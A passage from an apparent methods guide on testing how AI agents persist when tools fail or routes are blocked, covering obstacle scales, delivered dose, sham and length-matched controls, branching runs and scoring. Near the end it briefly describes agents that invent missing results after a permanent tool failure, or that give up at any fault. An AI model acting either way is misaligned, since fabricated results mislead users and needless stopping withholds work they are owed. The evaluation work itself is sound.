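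An agent that picked routes at random would need 1.25 tries on average to find an open one when 20% of routes are blocked, 1.7 at 40%, 2.5 at 60% and 5 at 80%. Raising the blocked share from 60% to 80% therefore adds ten times as many tries as raising it from 0% to 20%.

Counting blocked tools instead of blocked routes doesn't help, because some tools are used in more routes than others. In a five-step task of the kind Qian and colleagues use, there are 15 routes that divide the steps among single-step and composite tools without doing the whole task in one call. Banning the tool that does only step 1 removes 8 of these routes, while banning the tool that does steps 1 to 4 removes one.

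The probability that a tool call fails is easy to set, but equal increases in it change the size of the obstacle unevenly, in two opposite ways. The table is for a task that needs six successful calls and an agent that retries every failed call until it works.

| Chance that a call fails | Runs with at least one failure | Average extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.7 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.5 |
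| 30% | 88% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 6.0 |

Raising the failure rate from 0% to 10% affects nearly half of all runs, while raising it from 20% to 30% affects only another 14%. The extra work, by contrast, grows by a larger amount with each increase. Which measure matters depends on whether the agent struggles with any failure at all or with the number of retries.

The age of stale data is measured in hours or days, but its effect depends on how quickly the information changes. If a flight's seat count changes once a day on average, at random times, the chance that it has changed is 4% after an hour, 63% after a day and 86% after two days. A street address may still be correct after a year. The chance that the information is now wrong is a better scale than its age, and the size of the error may be better still. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta) includes stale data as one type of fault but does not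 grade it by age.

An experimenter can measure injected text in tokens, but a thousand tokens of irrelevant weather reports and a thousand tokens of false instructions are not equally large obstacles.

### Levels made by adding things up

Gupta also grades changes to the wording of a task, using a weighted count:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i \times [\text{edit } i \text{ applied}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the task contains that kind of edit and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the edit. In the experiments, the edits at level 0.1 swap in synonyms, change date formats and reorder the requirements. Level 0.2 adds irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from late 2024, succeeded in 96.9% of runs at level 0 and 88.1% at level 0.2.

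The fall may well be real, but the numbers 0.1 and 0.2 are little more than labels. Gupta gives no evidence that the second set of edits adds exactly as much difficulty as the first. The labels are also inconsistent, since the paper's formal definition puts reordering at level 0.2 and paraphrasing at 0.3.

The scale for faulty tools has a similar problem. Gupta defines three levels above zero, with failure rates of 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5%, but the kinds of fault change along with the rate. The lightest level has timeouts, slow responses and empty responses. The middle one has timeouts, rate limits, truncated data, changed data formats and stale data. The heaviest adds permanent rate limits and failures that spread from one tool to another. An agent that did worse at the heaviest level than at the middle one might be struggling with the higher failure rate or with the new kinds of fault.

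Gupta tested kinds of fault one at a time at the middle level. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% of runs with only rate limits. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the kind of fault matters, but it amounts to four runs, since each figure comes from 80 runs.

The main experiment used only two of the fault levels, zero and the middle one. At the middle level, success was 7.5 percentage points lower for agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and 10 points lower for agents that also review their own failures. Two levels are enough to show a decline, but not to show whether success falls steadily as faults increase or stays level and then drops sharply.

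### Wall density in the grid-world experiments

Arghal and colleagues tested enough levels of difficulty to show how performance changes as difficulty rises. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a square grid, marked with the model's position, the goal and all the walls, and asked for one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares across. Wall density ran from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze with no loops, in steps of 0.2. They did 3,000 runs across the 30 combinations of size and density. They set the model to low reasoning effort because, at higher effort, it did not finish reasoning about the largest and densest grids even with 10,000 tokens.

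The main measure was the share of moves that lay on a shortest route to the goal.

| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Equal steps in density had very unequal effects. The first four steps together lowered performance by 15.6 points, and the last step alone lowered it by 17.8. An experimenter who stopped at a density of 0.8 would have reported a gradual decline.

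Part of the final drop may come from how the score is calculated. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so random moves would score close to 50%. A maze with no loops has only one route between any two squares, so only one move at each point is optimal and random moves would score about 25%. Lee and McShea's correction for chance would account for this difference. Wrong turns are also harder to recover from in a loop-free maze, because the agent cannot rejoin the route further on and has to walk back.

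Accuracy fell roughly in line with distance to the goal up to about 20 steps, but once Arghal and colleagues accounted for grid size and density, distance mattered much only on the larger grids. Two mazes with the same shortest route can therefore differ in difficulty, and the number of extra steps an obstacle adds will not fully measure how hard it is.

They also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. These changes should make no difference, because each preserves the size, the density and the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, no change had a significant effect on success or accuracy. The lowest of the eight *p*-values was 0.179 and the largest effect size was about 0.11. Effects this small make a serious bias towards particular layouts unlikely.

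Anyone using a scale of obstacle size can copy this check. Swapping one obstacle for another of the same magnitude should not change the success rate. Rotation is a lenient version of the test because the maze keeps its structure. Comparing two different walls that require equally long detours would be more demanding.

Arghal and colleagues also ran experiments with objects in the grid. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

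In a harder grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent's tendency to pick up the key is clearer. This matters for obstacle design because an obstacle that adds something new and interesting to the environment can distract an agent as well as block it, and the extra steps in the detour don't account for the distraction.

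### Blocking events in CostBench

The walls in those grids were in place from the start, but Qian and colleagues block the agent partway through, in four ways. A ban makes the tool that the agent has just called fail, with a message. A preference change arrives as a new message from the user. The other two changes are unannounced. A price change gives every tool a new price, and a removal takes away composite tools of a particular length.

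The goal remains reachable after price and preference changes, which leave every route open, and after removals, which spare the single-step tools. Showing that it also remains reachable under bans requires a proof. Suppose a task has *n* steps, with a tool for every run of consecutive steps except the full run from 1 to *n*.

- Every plan has to begin with a tool that does steps 1 to *k*, where *k* is between 1 and *n* − 1. There are *n* − 1 of these tools, and banning them all makes the task impossible.
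- Now consider the plans that use two tools, one for steps 1 to *k* and the other for the rest. There are *n* − 1 of these plans and no tool appears in more than one, so each ban spoils at most one of them. Making the task impossible therefore takes at least *n* − 1 bans.

Up to *n* − 2 bans therefore always leave a way to complete the task. This allows up to three bans in a five-step task and five in a seven-step task.

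Qian and colleagues estimated the size of each event by comparing the cheapest plans before and after it. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one plan into the other and divided the total by the length of the longer plan.

| Event | Does the agent get a message? | Average change in the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ban | yes | 0.538 |
| Price change | no | 0.378 |
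| Preference change | yes | 0.295 |
| Removal of composite tools | no | 0.214 |

The amount of change in the best plan did not predict how hard an event was. Bans changed the plan most, but price changes lowered performance more. After a price change, the share of runs in which the model made exactly the cheapest sequence of calls fell by about 20 points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. After a ban, it fell by only about 5 to 10 points for either model. Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent has to detect a price change before it can respond. It also has to redo every comparison it has made, whereas after a ban the old prices still hold.

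Scores in seven-step tasks fell as the number of events increased. Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the cheapest sequence in about 45% of runs with no events and about 10% after three price changes. Qwen3-14B's rate fell to zero after two price changes. Repeated bans also lowered the scores substantially.

A constant success rate at each price change could explain this drop more simply than an agent that gets worse as the changes accumulate. If Gemini replanned perfectly after 60% of price changes, regardless of how many it had already met, its score would fall from 45% to 45% × 0.6³, or 9.7%. The score also excludes runs that failed to reach the goal, so it cannot show whether an agent gave up.

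### When a larger obstacle is also a different one

Many obstacles that share a single scale differ in kind, as a price change and a ban do. A larger obstacle may be harder to notice, leave fewer alternatives or require a skill that smaller ones do not. Success would then fall as obstacles got larger, even if size itself had no effect.

Liu and colleagues varied how easy a failure was to notice while keeping the blocked tools and the remaining routes the same. They changed only the behaviour of the stand-in tools. Some returned an error message. Others silently returned a useless value, such as a refund status of "tuna". A third group did something related to, but different from, what the agent needed. All four models did worst with the silent failures. They were also somewhat more likely to pass on bad values. The environment rejected 12.0% of tool calls for using output from an unreliable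 tool under silent failures, compared with 9.7% under explicit errors.

*OrchestraBench* found a starker contrast between obstacles. In 30 runs of each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always recovered from a failed tool call but never from polluted context, conflicting outputs from helper agents or an action taken too early. Retrying did not help with those three because the fault was still there. When the same kind of task had a business setting, the recovery rate for the failed tool call fell from 100% to 70%, so even the surrounding story can change an obstacle's difficulty.

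Walls can also be hard to notice. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model in late 2025, both retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers dropped this version because they could no longer tell whether an agent lacked ability or goal-directedness. A hidden wall tests exploration and memory as well as persistence, and a longer one requires more exploration and memory.

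The number of alternatives is harder to isolate. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) wrote 830 database questions, each with at least two separate solutions, and disabled the first relevant function the agent called. The agent then received an error message with an instruction to try a different function. With over four thousand functions to search, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%.

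These drops need not come from a shortage of routes, since the agent always had a working one. Wang and colleagues also ran a version without a search function, in which they showed the agent 3, 9, 27 or 81 functions, including all the ones it needed. When a function failed, Qwen2.5's performance dropped only a little with 3 functions but much more with 81, to below 40%. Only the number of irrelevant functions had changed. Experimenters should therefore count working routes and irrelevant options separately, rather than combine them into one "number of alternatives".

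The reasons for failure also changed. With 3 functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 211 questions wrong, about half of them because it misused the right function. With 81, it got 510 wrong, and in 55% of those it never tried the right function, which was on the list. Adding functions therefore shifted the test from measuring skill with a tool to measuring the ability to find one.

Arghal and colleagues found a similar shift by training a probe to decode the model's internal map of the grid. At a wall density of 0.2, 88% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was heading for the goal with a faulty map. At a density of 1, only 37% were. Some of this decline is probably due to chance, because a random move is more likely to be right on an open map, and the probe makes mistakes. But mistakes may have different causes at opposite ends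 of a scale.

The evidence on whether a longer remaining route makes a task harder seems contradictory at first. Wang and colleagues report that the number of calls in the backup plan did not affect difficulty. Liu and colleagues left open either only the shortest route or only the longest. Accuracy was far lower with the longest route, where GPT-5.4 got 11.4% of tasks right.

The range of lengths probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues' questions take at most three steps, while the shortest solution to any task in *PlanBench-XL* takes at least five calls. A test that compares one extra call with two may find no effect even if length matters. The *PlanBench-XL* comparison may be confounded, because leaving only the longest route open can require blocking a different set of tools.

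The remedy is to vary only the number of extra tool calls and hold everything else constant. In the invented report example, the blocks add 2, 6 or 12 calls. Suppose the agent needs approvals from other departments, and each takes one call to request and one to collect. The three blocks then require 1, 3 or 6 approvals, all through the same two tools. At every size, the agent gets the same error message and has exactly one acceptable route left. If the large block instead required the agent to write a script, a fall in success might only show that the agent was bad at scripting.

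An experimenter can't lengthen a detour without changing anything else. Six approvals add more text to the agent's conversation than one does, and give the agent more chances to lose track. These effects are part of a longer detour, so it is reasonable to leave them in. But the experimenter can keep the message, the tools and the number of open routes the same while varying the length.

### Choosing the levels from a pilot

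A small pilot can find the useful range of obstacle sizes, since nobody can know in advance which will be too easy or too hard for a particular agent. Four to six levels are usually enough, counting no obstacle as one.

1. **Build a wide range of one kind of obstacle.** Compute the detour cost of each version. Then run the best remaining route as a fixed script and check that it passes the outcome test within the step limit. This catches obstacles that are impossible by accident.

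2. **Start with widely spaced sizes.** Multiplying works better than adding when the right range is unknown. For the invented report task, the pilot might use detours of 0, 2, 8 and 32 calls, with 10 to 20 runs at each. Such small samples can only sort the sizes into easy, middling and hard. An agent that truly succeeds half the time will score anywhere from 2 to 8 out of 10 in about 98% of pilots.

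3. **Find where success falls.** If it is still high at the largest size, add larger ones. If it drops from nearly all runs to nearly none between two neighbouring sizes, add sizes in between. If it is already low at the smallest size, the agent may be failing to notice the obstacle or to change plan at all, and adding length will reveal little.

4. **Read some runs at every size.** Check that the agent saw the same message, used the same tools and failed for similar reasons. If the large obstacle produces a new kind of failure, redesign it or treat it as a separate experiment.

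5. **Test the scale at one middle size.** Make a second obstacle with the same detour cost and a different layout. If success clearly differs between the two, something besides detour cost is at work.

6. **Place the final levels.** Use one level with no obstacle, one where success is close to the baseline, one to three where it is falling, and one where it is low. With a budget of 600 runs, four levels get 150 runs each and six get 100, so every extra level makes the others less precise. In the invented example, success at the largest detour is still 45%, so a fifth level at around 20 calls would show whether it keeps falling.

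7. **Fix everything and start again.** Write down the levels and the rule for step limits, then run the main experiment on fresh tasks and leave the pilot runs out of the results. An experimenter who chose a level because the pilot happened to give a striking result there would otherwise count that luck as evidence.

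## Delivering the obstacle and running the controls

An agent may face a smaller obstacle than the experimenter intended, or none at all. The nominal dose is the size the experimenter sets, such as a 20% chance that a tool call fails. The delivered dose is the size the agent encounters. If the delivered dose is much smaller and the experimenter plots success against the nominal dose, an agent that barely encountered the obstacle will appear to have overcome it.

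### How 20% can turn into 2%

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. To measure robustness to faults, they divided each agent's accuracy with injected faults by its accuracy without them, and capped the result at 1. Most models scored near 1, and the researchers concluded that models cope well with technical failures.

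Their appendix describes how the faults reach the agent. A wrapper, which is a piece of code between the agent and its tools, draws a fault on 20% of calls. Most of these are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors. In the appendix's pseudocode, the wrapper then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

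$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

The agent therefore has to handle a fault in about 2% of calls. In about another 18%, the wrapper draws a fault, but the agent gets a normal result after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

The text beside the pseudocode describes the retries differently: "the agent may retry the operation". If the agent did the retrying, it would see every fault, and the delivered dose would be the full 20%. That is almost ten times the dose implied by the pseudocode, and a reader who skipped the pseudocode would assume the larger figure.

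The difference greatly affects the score. An agent that makes ten calls would meet at least one fault in about 19% of runs at a rate of 2.1% per call, and in 89% at 20% per call. If any visible fault ruined its run, the agent would still keep 81% of its normal accuracy at the lower rate, but only 11% at the higher one. If the pseudocode is right, near-perfect scores were close to guaranteed, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents handle faults.

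The remedy is to log the exact text that enters the agent's conversation and calculate the dose from that log. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) ran this kind of check on coding agents whose harness is meant to give them a plan before they first edit a file. Varun recorded separately whether a run belonged to the planning condition, whether a request qualified, whether the trigger fired, whether the plan arrived and when a file changed. In the public data for one such system, two runs had a recorded trigger but no stored plan. For 260 runs that had both, Varun confirmed that the exact text of the plan appeared in the conversation.

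### Making sure the agent meets the block

An exposed run is one in which the agent met the perturbation. Suppose two tools can upload a file and the experimenter breaks one of them. An agent that picks each tool half the time succeeds in 90% of runs that avoid the broken tool and 60% of runs that hit it. Its overall success rate is 75%, which doesn't describe its performance in either kind of run. A second agent that happens to always choose the working tool scores 90% and looks more persistent, even though it never met the perturbation.

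Breaking whatever the agent does at step 4 has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, so step 4 may be the upload in one run and a search in the next.

ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Tools Fail*, solves this by letting the agent's own choice decide where the fault lands. Three quarters of its 400 tasks contain groups of interchangeable tools or chains of tools. The rule works like this:

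1. The experimenters assign the fault to the whole group.
2. The first tool that the agent calls from the group gets the fault.
3. The software switches the fault off for the rest of the group, so that an alternative still works.
4. A temporary fault affects only that first call, while a permanent one lasts for the rest of the run.

In tasks with several parallel branches, each branch has its own fault. The researchers also set the faulty response in advance, so every model gets the same message.

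Under this rule, an agent cannot avoid the fault by preferring one tool over another. It can still miss the fault if it fails earlier or makes up the answer to that step instead of calling a tool, so ToolMaze records whether each run was exposed to the fault.

The dose also depends on how long the fault lasts. Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 with a prompt warning that tools might fail. On average, the models recovered from 81% of temporary faults that came with an error message, but only 38% of permanent ones. A temporary fault adds only one call to the route if the agent retries.

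### When to block

A block at the first step comes before the agent has started any work, and a block at the last step leaves it almost nothing to do afterwards. Using the same step number for every task doesn't solve this, because step 5 is near the end of a 6-call route but near the start of a 30-call one. One solution is to run each task unblocked, count the actions, and place the block at a fixed fraction of that count.

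Qian and colleagues instead time the blocks in *CostBench* by the length of the best remaining route:

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \max\left(1, \left\lfloor \frac{L_i}{B - i} \right\rfloor\right)$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the step at which block *i* occurs, with *t*₀ = 0. *L*ᵢ is the number of calls on the best remaining route after that block, *B* is the planned number of blocks, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a 6-call route and two planned blocks, the first block comes at step 3. If the best route from there takes 4 calls, the second comes at step 7.

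As written, the formula puts the last block on the final call of the remaining route. An experimenter who wants the agent to have more work left could divide by *B* − *i* + 1. If 4 calls remained after the first, the blocks would then come at steps 2 and 4.

Every agent meets the first block at the same step, but the timing of later blocks depends on what the agent has done. Qian and colleagues argue that this is fair because an agent that has left the best route has already failed their exact-match test. In a persistence test, an agent can leave the best route and still succeed, so their argument doesn't apply. Using one block per run avoids the problem.

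Qian and colleagues also exclude runs that did not encounter the planned number of blocks. This ensures that every remaining run received the full dose, but it can distort a comparison with the baseline. Some runs miss a block because the agent was already lost. Removing those runs from the blocked group, while keeping equally lost runs in the baseline, makes the blocked agents look better than they are. Varun therefore advises against estimating an average effect only from runs in which the agent received the intervention. The safest course is to get exposure close to 100% and report it at every obstacle size.

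### Three controls

Even when every agent meets the block, a fall in success can have other causes. Three controls help to separate them.

| Control | What the agent gets | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated baseline | The same task with no change | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Sham change | An interruption of the same size that blocks nothing | The effect of being interrupted or reading extra text |
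| Length-matched task | An unblocked task as long as the detour route | The effect of having more steps to complete |

Repeated baseline runs measure the stochastic floor, which is how often two unperturbed runs of the same task already end differently by chance. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the floor is

$$2p(1-p)$$

In the invented report task, 90 of 100 unblocked runs succeed, so if an experimenter picks two unblocked runs at random, one will succeed and the other fail about 18% of the time. An experimenter who compared only one blocked run with one baseline run could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the block.

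Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at zero temperature for every model that allowed it, and the outcomes still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding differences and the number of other requests the server is handling.

The experimenter should alternate baseline and blocked runs, because server load can affect the results. Both kinds of run should also use the same prompt. Zhu, Ma and colleagues describe giving their warning about tool failures only in the runs that had faults. When neither group had the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of fault-free tasks and 49% of tasks that had temporary faults with error messages. With the warning, it completed 75.5% of the tasks with these faults. Comparing that figure with the roughly 76% it achieved on fault-free tasks without the warning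 makes the faults look almost harmless.

The sham control matters because a change that blocks nothing can still lower an agent's success rate. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. In 67 runs where the agent had correct information, they interrupted it and asked it to reconsider its plan. Although nothing stood in the agent's way, success fell by 15 percentage points.

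A good sham matches the real block in timing, length and source. In the invented report task, the real block is an error message from the upload tool. The sham could be an equally long error message, shown at the same point in the run, about a calendar tool that the task doesn't need. If success falls as much after the sham as after the block, the blocked route may have contributed little to the drop. This control differs from rotating a maze, which checks the difficulty scale and involves no interruption. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend a similar placebo, inert text with the same number of tokens and turns, for testing claims about an agent's history.

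The length-matched control is needed because agents fail longer tasks more often even when nothing blocks them. With the large block, the best route through the report task takes 18 calls. Its control is an unblocked task that takes 18 calls with the same tools, such as a report that needs six approvals listed in the instructions. The count of 18 should include any calls the agent makes before the block and then has to abandon.

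The agent succeeded in 45 of 100 runs with the large block. If it also succeeds in about 45 runs of the control, the length of the route could explain the entire drop in the success rate. If it does much better in the control, meeting the block partway through also lowers the success rate.

### Branching from an identical state

Even with all three controls, the blocked and unblocked runs are separate and may have diverged before the block. Branching removes this difference. The experimenter saves a run just before the block, makes two copies, blocks one and lets both continue.

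Xiao and colleagues used branching to study a repair, but the same design works for an obstacle. They ran each household task normally, then repeated it and, a quarter of the way through, replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen one or two actions earlier. This did not change the simulated house. For example, an agent that had opened a drawer might be shown the room as it was before.

The researchers split the run after 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions. One copy continued unchanged. The other got a refresh, in which the harness took an extra "look" action and gave the agent an up-to-date description. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The researchers also checked that both copies had identical histories.

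The agent succeeded less often when its information was older. On a set of 75 tasks, it succeeded without a refresh in 81% of runs with correct information, 68% with information one step old and 60% with information two steps old. Success was 72% when the information was completely hidden, so outdated information was more harmful than none.

The paired copies show what the refresh did to each task. A rescue is a task that failed without the refresh and succeeded with it, and a harm is the reverse.

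| Tasks | Information before the refresh | Rescues | Harms | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93, refresh after one action | correct | 0 | 6 | −6.5 points |
| 93, refresh after one action | two steps old | 15 | 4 | +11.8 points |
| 106 | correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| 106 | two steps old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

The agent completed 93 of the 106 tasks in its normal run. With correct information, the copy without a refresh completes these 93 again, so a refresh has no failures to rescue. With information two steps old, 59 of the 93 tasks succeeded both with and without a refresh, and 15 failed both ways.

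The average benefit of the refresh is uncertain. For the 106 tasks with outdated information, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +16.0 points, and in a second set of 100 tasks the gain was only 4 points. The refresh also affected more tasks than the average suggests, changing the outcome of 27 of the 106, 10 of them for the worse.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the timing of a refresh also matters, but the evidence is weaker. In the 93 tasks, they compared the effect of a refresh on outdated information with its effect on correct information. The gap was 14 points when the refresh was immediate, and 18, 15 and 14 points when it came after 1, 2 and 4 actions. The interval around the figure for an immediate refresh is more than 20 points wide, so the differences between the four gaps could easily be due to chance.

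They also ran a sham refresh, which took the same extra action but hid the new description from the agent. Among 65 tasks with information two steps old, the real refresh after four actions rescued 10 and harmed 1. The sham rescued 9, including 8 of the same tasks, and harmed 2. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the agent reading the new description, though that would have been the obvious explanation without the sham.

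When researchers branch a run to test an obstacle, greedy decoding makes each paired difference repeatable, but a few extra words in the conversation may be enough to change the outcome of a fragile run. A third copy of each run, with a sham block, shows how many outcomes change for that reason.

### The same average from different pairs

Suppose the experimenter in the invented report task saves 100 runs just before the small block and continues each one both with and without it. As before, 90 succeed without the block and 86 succeed with it. At least two very different sets of paired outcomes could produce these totals.

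| Invented example: 100 pairs | Succeed both ways | Harmed by the block | Rescued by the block | Fail both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 86 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Case B | 77 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

In case A, the block turns four successes into failures and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. In case B, it changes 22 outcomes. A block can turn a failure into a success if, for example, the error makes the agent look at the folder again and notice that it was about to upload last month's report.

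If the agent behaves deterministically, the experimenter can read the individual runs to find what distinguishes the 13 harmed from the 9 rescued. If the model picks its words at random, case B may need no such explanation. Suppose every unblocked copy has a 90% chance of success, every blocked copy has an 86% chance, and the two are independent. We would then expect 100 × 0.90 × 0.14, or about 13, harms and 100 × 0.10 × 0.86, or about 9, rescues. These numbers match case B, even though the block lowers every run's chance of success by the same 4 points.

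### What branching cannot control

Branching gives both copies the same past, but they may still draw different random numbers afterwards. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures whether a coding agent benefits from saving its work at a given moment, had this problem because the experimenters could not fix the model's random seed. When the experimenters repeated a comparison, the difference between two matched copies could change sign. They repeated the unstable comparisons and kept all the results, including contradictory ones.

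For a persistence test, the experimenter can make several blocked and several unblocked copies of each saved run and compare their success rates. Comparing two unblocked copies also gives the stochastic floor from that exact point. In the invented example, where each copy has a 90% chance of success, about 9 of 100 unblocked pairs would look like harms by chance, and another 9 like rescues.

Running more copies improves the estimate of the block's average effect but doesn't show how many runs the block would rescue or harm. Xiao and colleagues note that the two success rates alone do not determine these numbers. If 90% of runs succeed without the block and 86% succeed with it, the block could harm anywhere from 4% to 14% of runs and rescue from 0% to 10%. The experimenter should report the difference in success rates and not present the observed flips as individual effects.

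The environment can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Without a fixed random seed, copies restored from the same state differed from one another in 17 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 22 when 20% failed. When the researchers gave every copy of a state the same seed, the copies matched one another but differed from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and 20 at the 20% rate. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the saved state did not include the run's position in that sequence, so every seeded copy started from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved the position as well, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

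The final grade was the same every time, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the fault. Comparing the seeded copies with each other would also have missed it. The experimenter has to compare an unblocked copy with the original run.

Saving the position is not enough once the copies diverge. A blocked agent makes extra calls, which use up random numbers, so a failure that hits the seventh call in one copy may hit a different call in the other. To prevent this, the experimenter can tie each failure to the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called it. Qian and colleagues set their tool prices in a similar way, calculating each price from a fixed seed, the task and the tool's name, so the order of the calls doesn't affect the prices.

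Some parts of a run are hard to save. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* include the agent's files and conversation but not its running programs or open tool sessions. If the block involves an expired login, such a checkpoint might lose the session that the experiment depends on. In the deterministic physics simulator of *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), by contrast, the two branches have bit-for-bit identical histories before they split.

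Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest checking instead that restored and original runs have similar results over many repeats, within a margin chosen in advance. Branching alone does not prove causation, as *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also cautions. Experimenters still have to report their repeats, their controls and anything else that differed between the copies.

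## Scoring success after the obstacle

After the runs, the experimenter has to decide which ones to include in the score and how to allow for those that would have failed even without the obstacle. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### All runs or only exposed runs

Post-perturbation success is the share of perturbed runs that pass the outcome test. The experimenter can calculate it over every run in the blocked condition, or only over exposed runs, in which the agent met the block:

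$$S_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{all perturbed runs}} \qquad S_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\text{successes in exposed runs}}{\text{exposed runs}}$$

The score over all runs can be compared fairly with the baseline because the agent cannot remove a run from the count. This score is misleading when many runs never reach the block. Scoring only the exposed runs, which do reach it, avoids that problem, but the agent's behaviour then determines which runs are counted.

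Results from ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of failing tools, show how much the two scores can differ. In one set of 100 tasks, a tool was set to return wrong data once per run. The published rates work out to 7 recoveries each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, but Claude met the fault in 94 runs and Qwen in only 61. Qwen therefore has the higher recovery rate over exposed runs, 11% to Claude's 7%, but the two are almost level over all runs, with 8 and 9 successes. Seven recoveries are too few to rank the models, but Qwen's apparent lead comes entirely from excluding the runs that never met the fault. With no fault, Qwen completed 42 of these tasks and Claude completed 81.

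The remedy is to count only the baseline runs that reach the point where the obstacle would appear. Suppose that in the invented report task, 94 of 100 baseline runs reach the upload tool and 90 succeed. With the medium block, 94 reach it and 74 succeed. Among runs that reach the tool, the success rate is therefore 79% with the block and 96% without it. Comparing 79% with the overall baseline rate of 90% would make the block look less harmful than it is.

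### Recovery in ToolMaze

ToolMaze divides its 400 tasks equally among four levels, which differ mainly in what the agent can do when a tool fails.

| Level | Ways round a failed tool | Average route (tool calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5.3 |
| 2 | Another tool, or a few simpler ones, can do the same job | 5.8 |
| 3 | A different sequence of tools can replace the whole blocked sequence | 6.7 |
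| 4 | Several parts of the task each have such alternatives | 11.0 |

Each task comes in a fault-free version and four faulty ones. An open fault produces an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". A hidden fault produces normal-looking output with something wrong in it, such as a negative price or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Either kind can be temporary or permanent. Each model completes 2,000 runs of up to 25 steps each.

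Zhu and colleagues report success over all runs and a recovery rate over exposed runs. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route, or stops when no route is left. A recovery counts even if the run later fails for another reason, so the recovery rate isn't the same as success over exposed runs. With open temporary faults and the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-397B recovered in 78% of exposed runs but finished only 42% of all tasks. GLM-5.1 recovered less often, in 67% of exposed runs, but finished more of the tasks, at 60%.

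The average recovery rates given earlier were for open faults only. This table adds those for hidden faults, from the same nine models and with the same warning that tools might fail:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden | 28% | 18% |

The 38% is a better measure than the 81% of how well agents find a new route, although it mixes tasks that have another route with tasks that don't. When a fault is hidden, the agent must also notice that something is wrong.

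Recovery was best at level 2, where a single substitution is enough. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 61% of open permanent faults at level 2, 35% at level 3 and 34% at level 4. At level 1, where the only way to "recover" was to stop, the rate was 26%.

### Whether a justified stop counts

There is a good case for giving credit to an agent that stops at level 1. A permanent fault there leaves no route to the goal, so an agent that continues can only invent the missing result or act without it. In one of the case studies, a date-conversion tool fails permanently and a model keeps calling the later tools. It should score lower than a model that stopped and explained the problem, since the difference should matter to anyone deploying an agent.

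An agent that has stopped is no longer working towards the result. Worse, a stop that happens to be justified can look just like a habit of giving up. An agent that stopped at the first sign of any permanent fault would score 100% at level 1 and 0% at the other three levels, averaging 25%. Two of the nine real models averaged 26% and 28% on open permanent faults.

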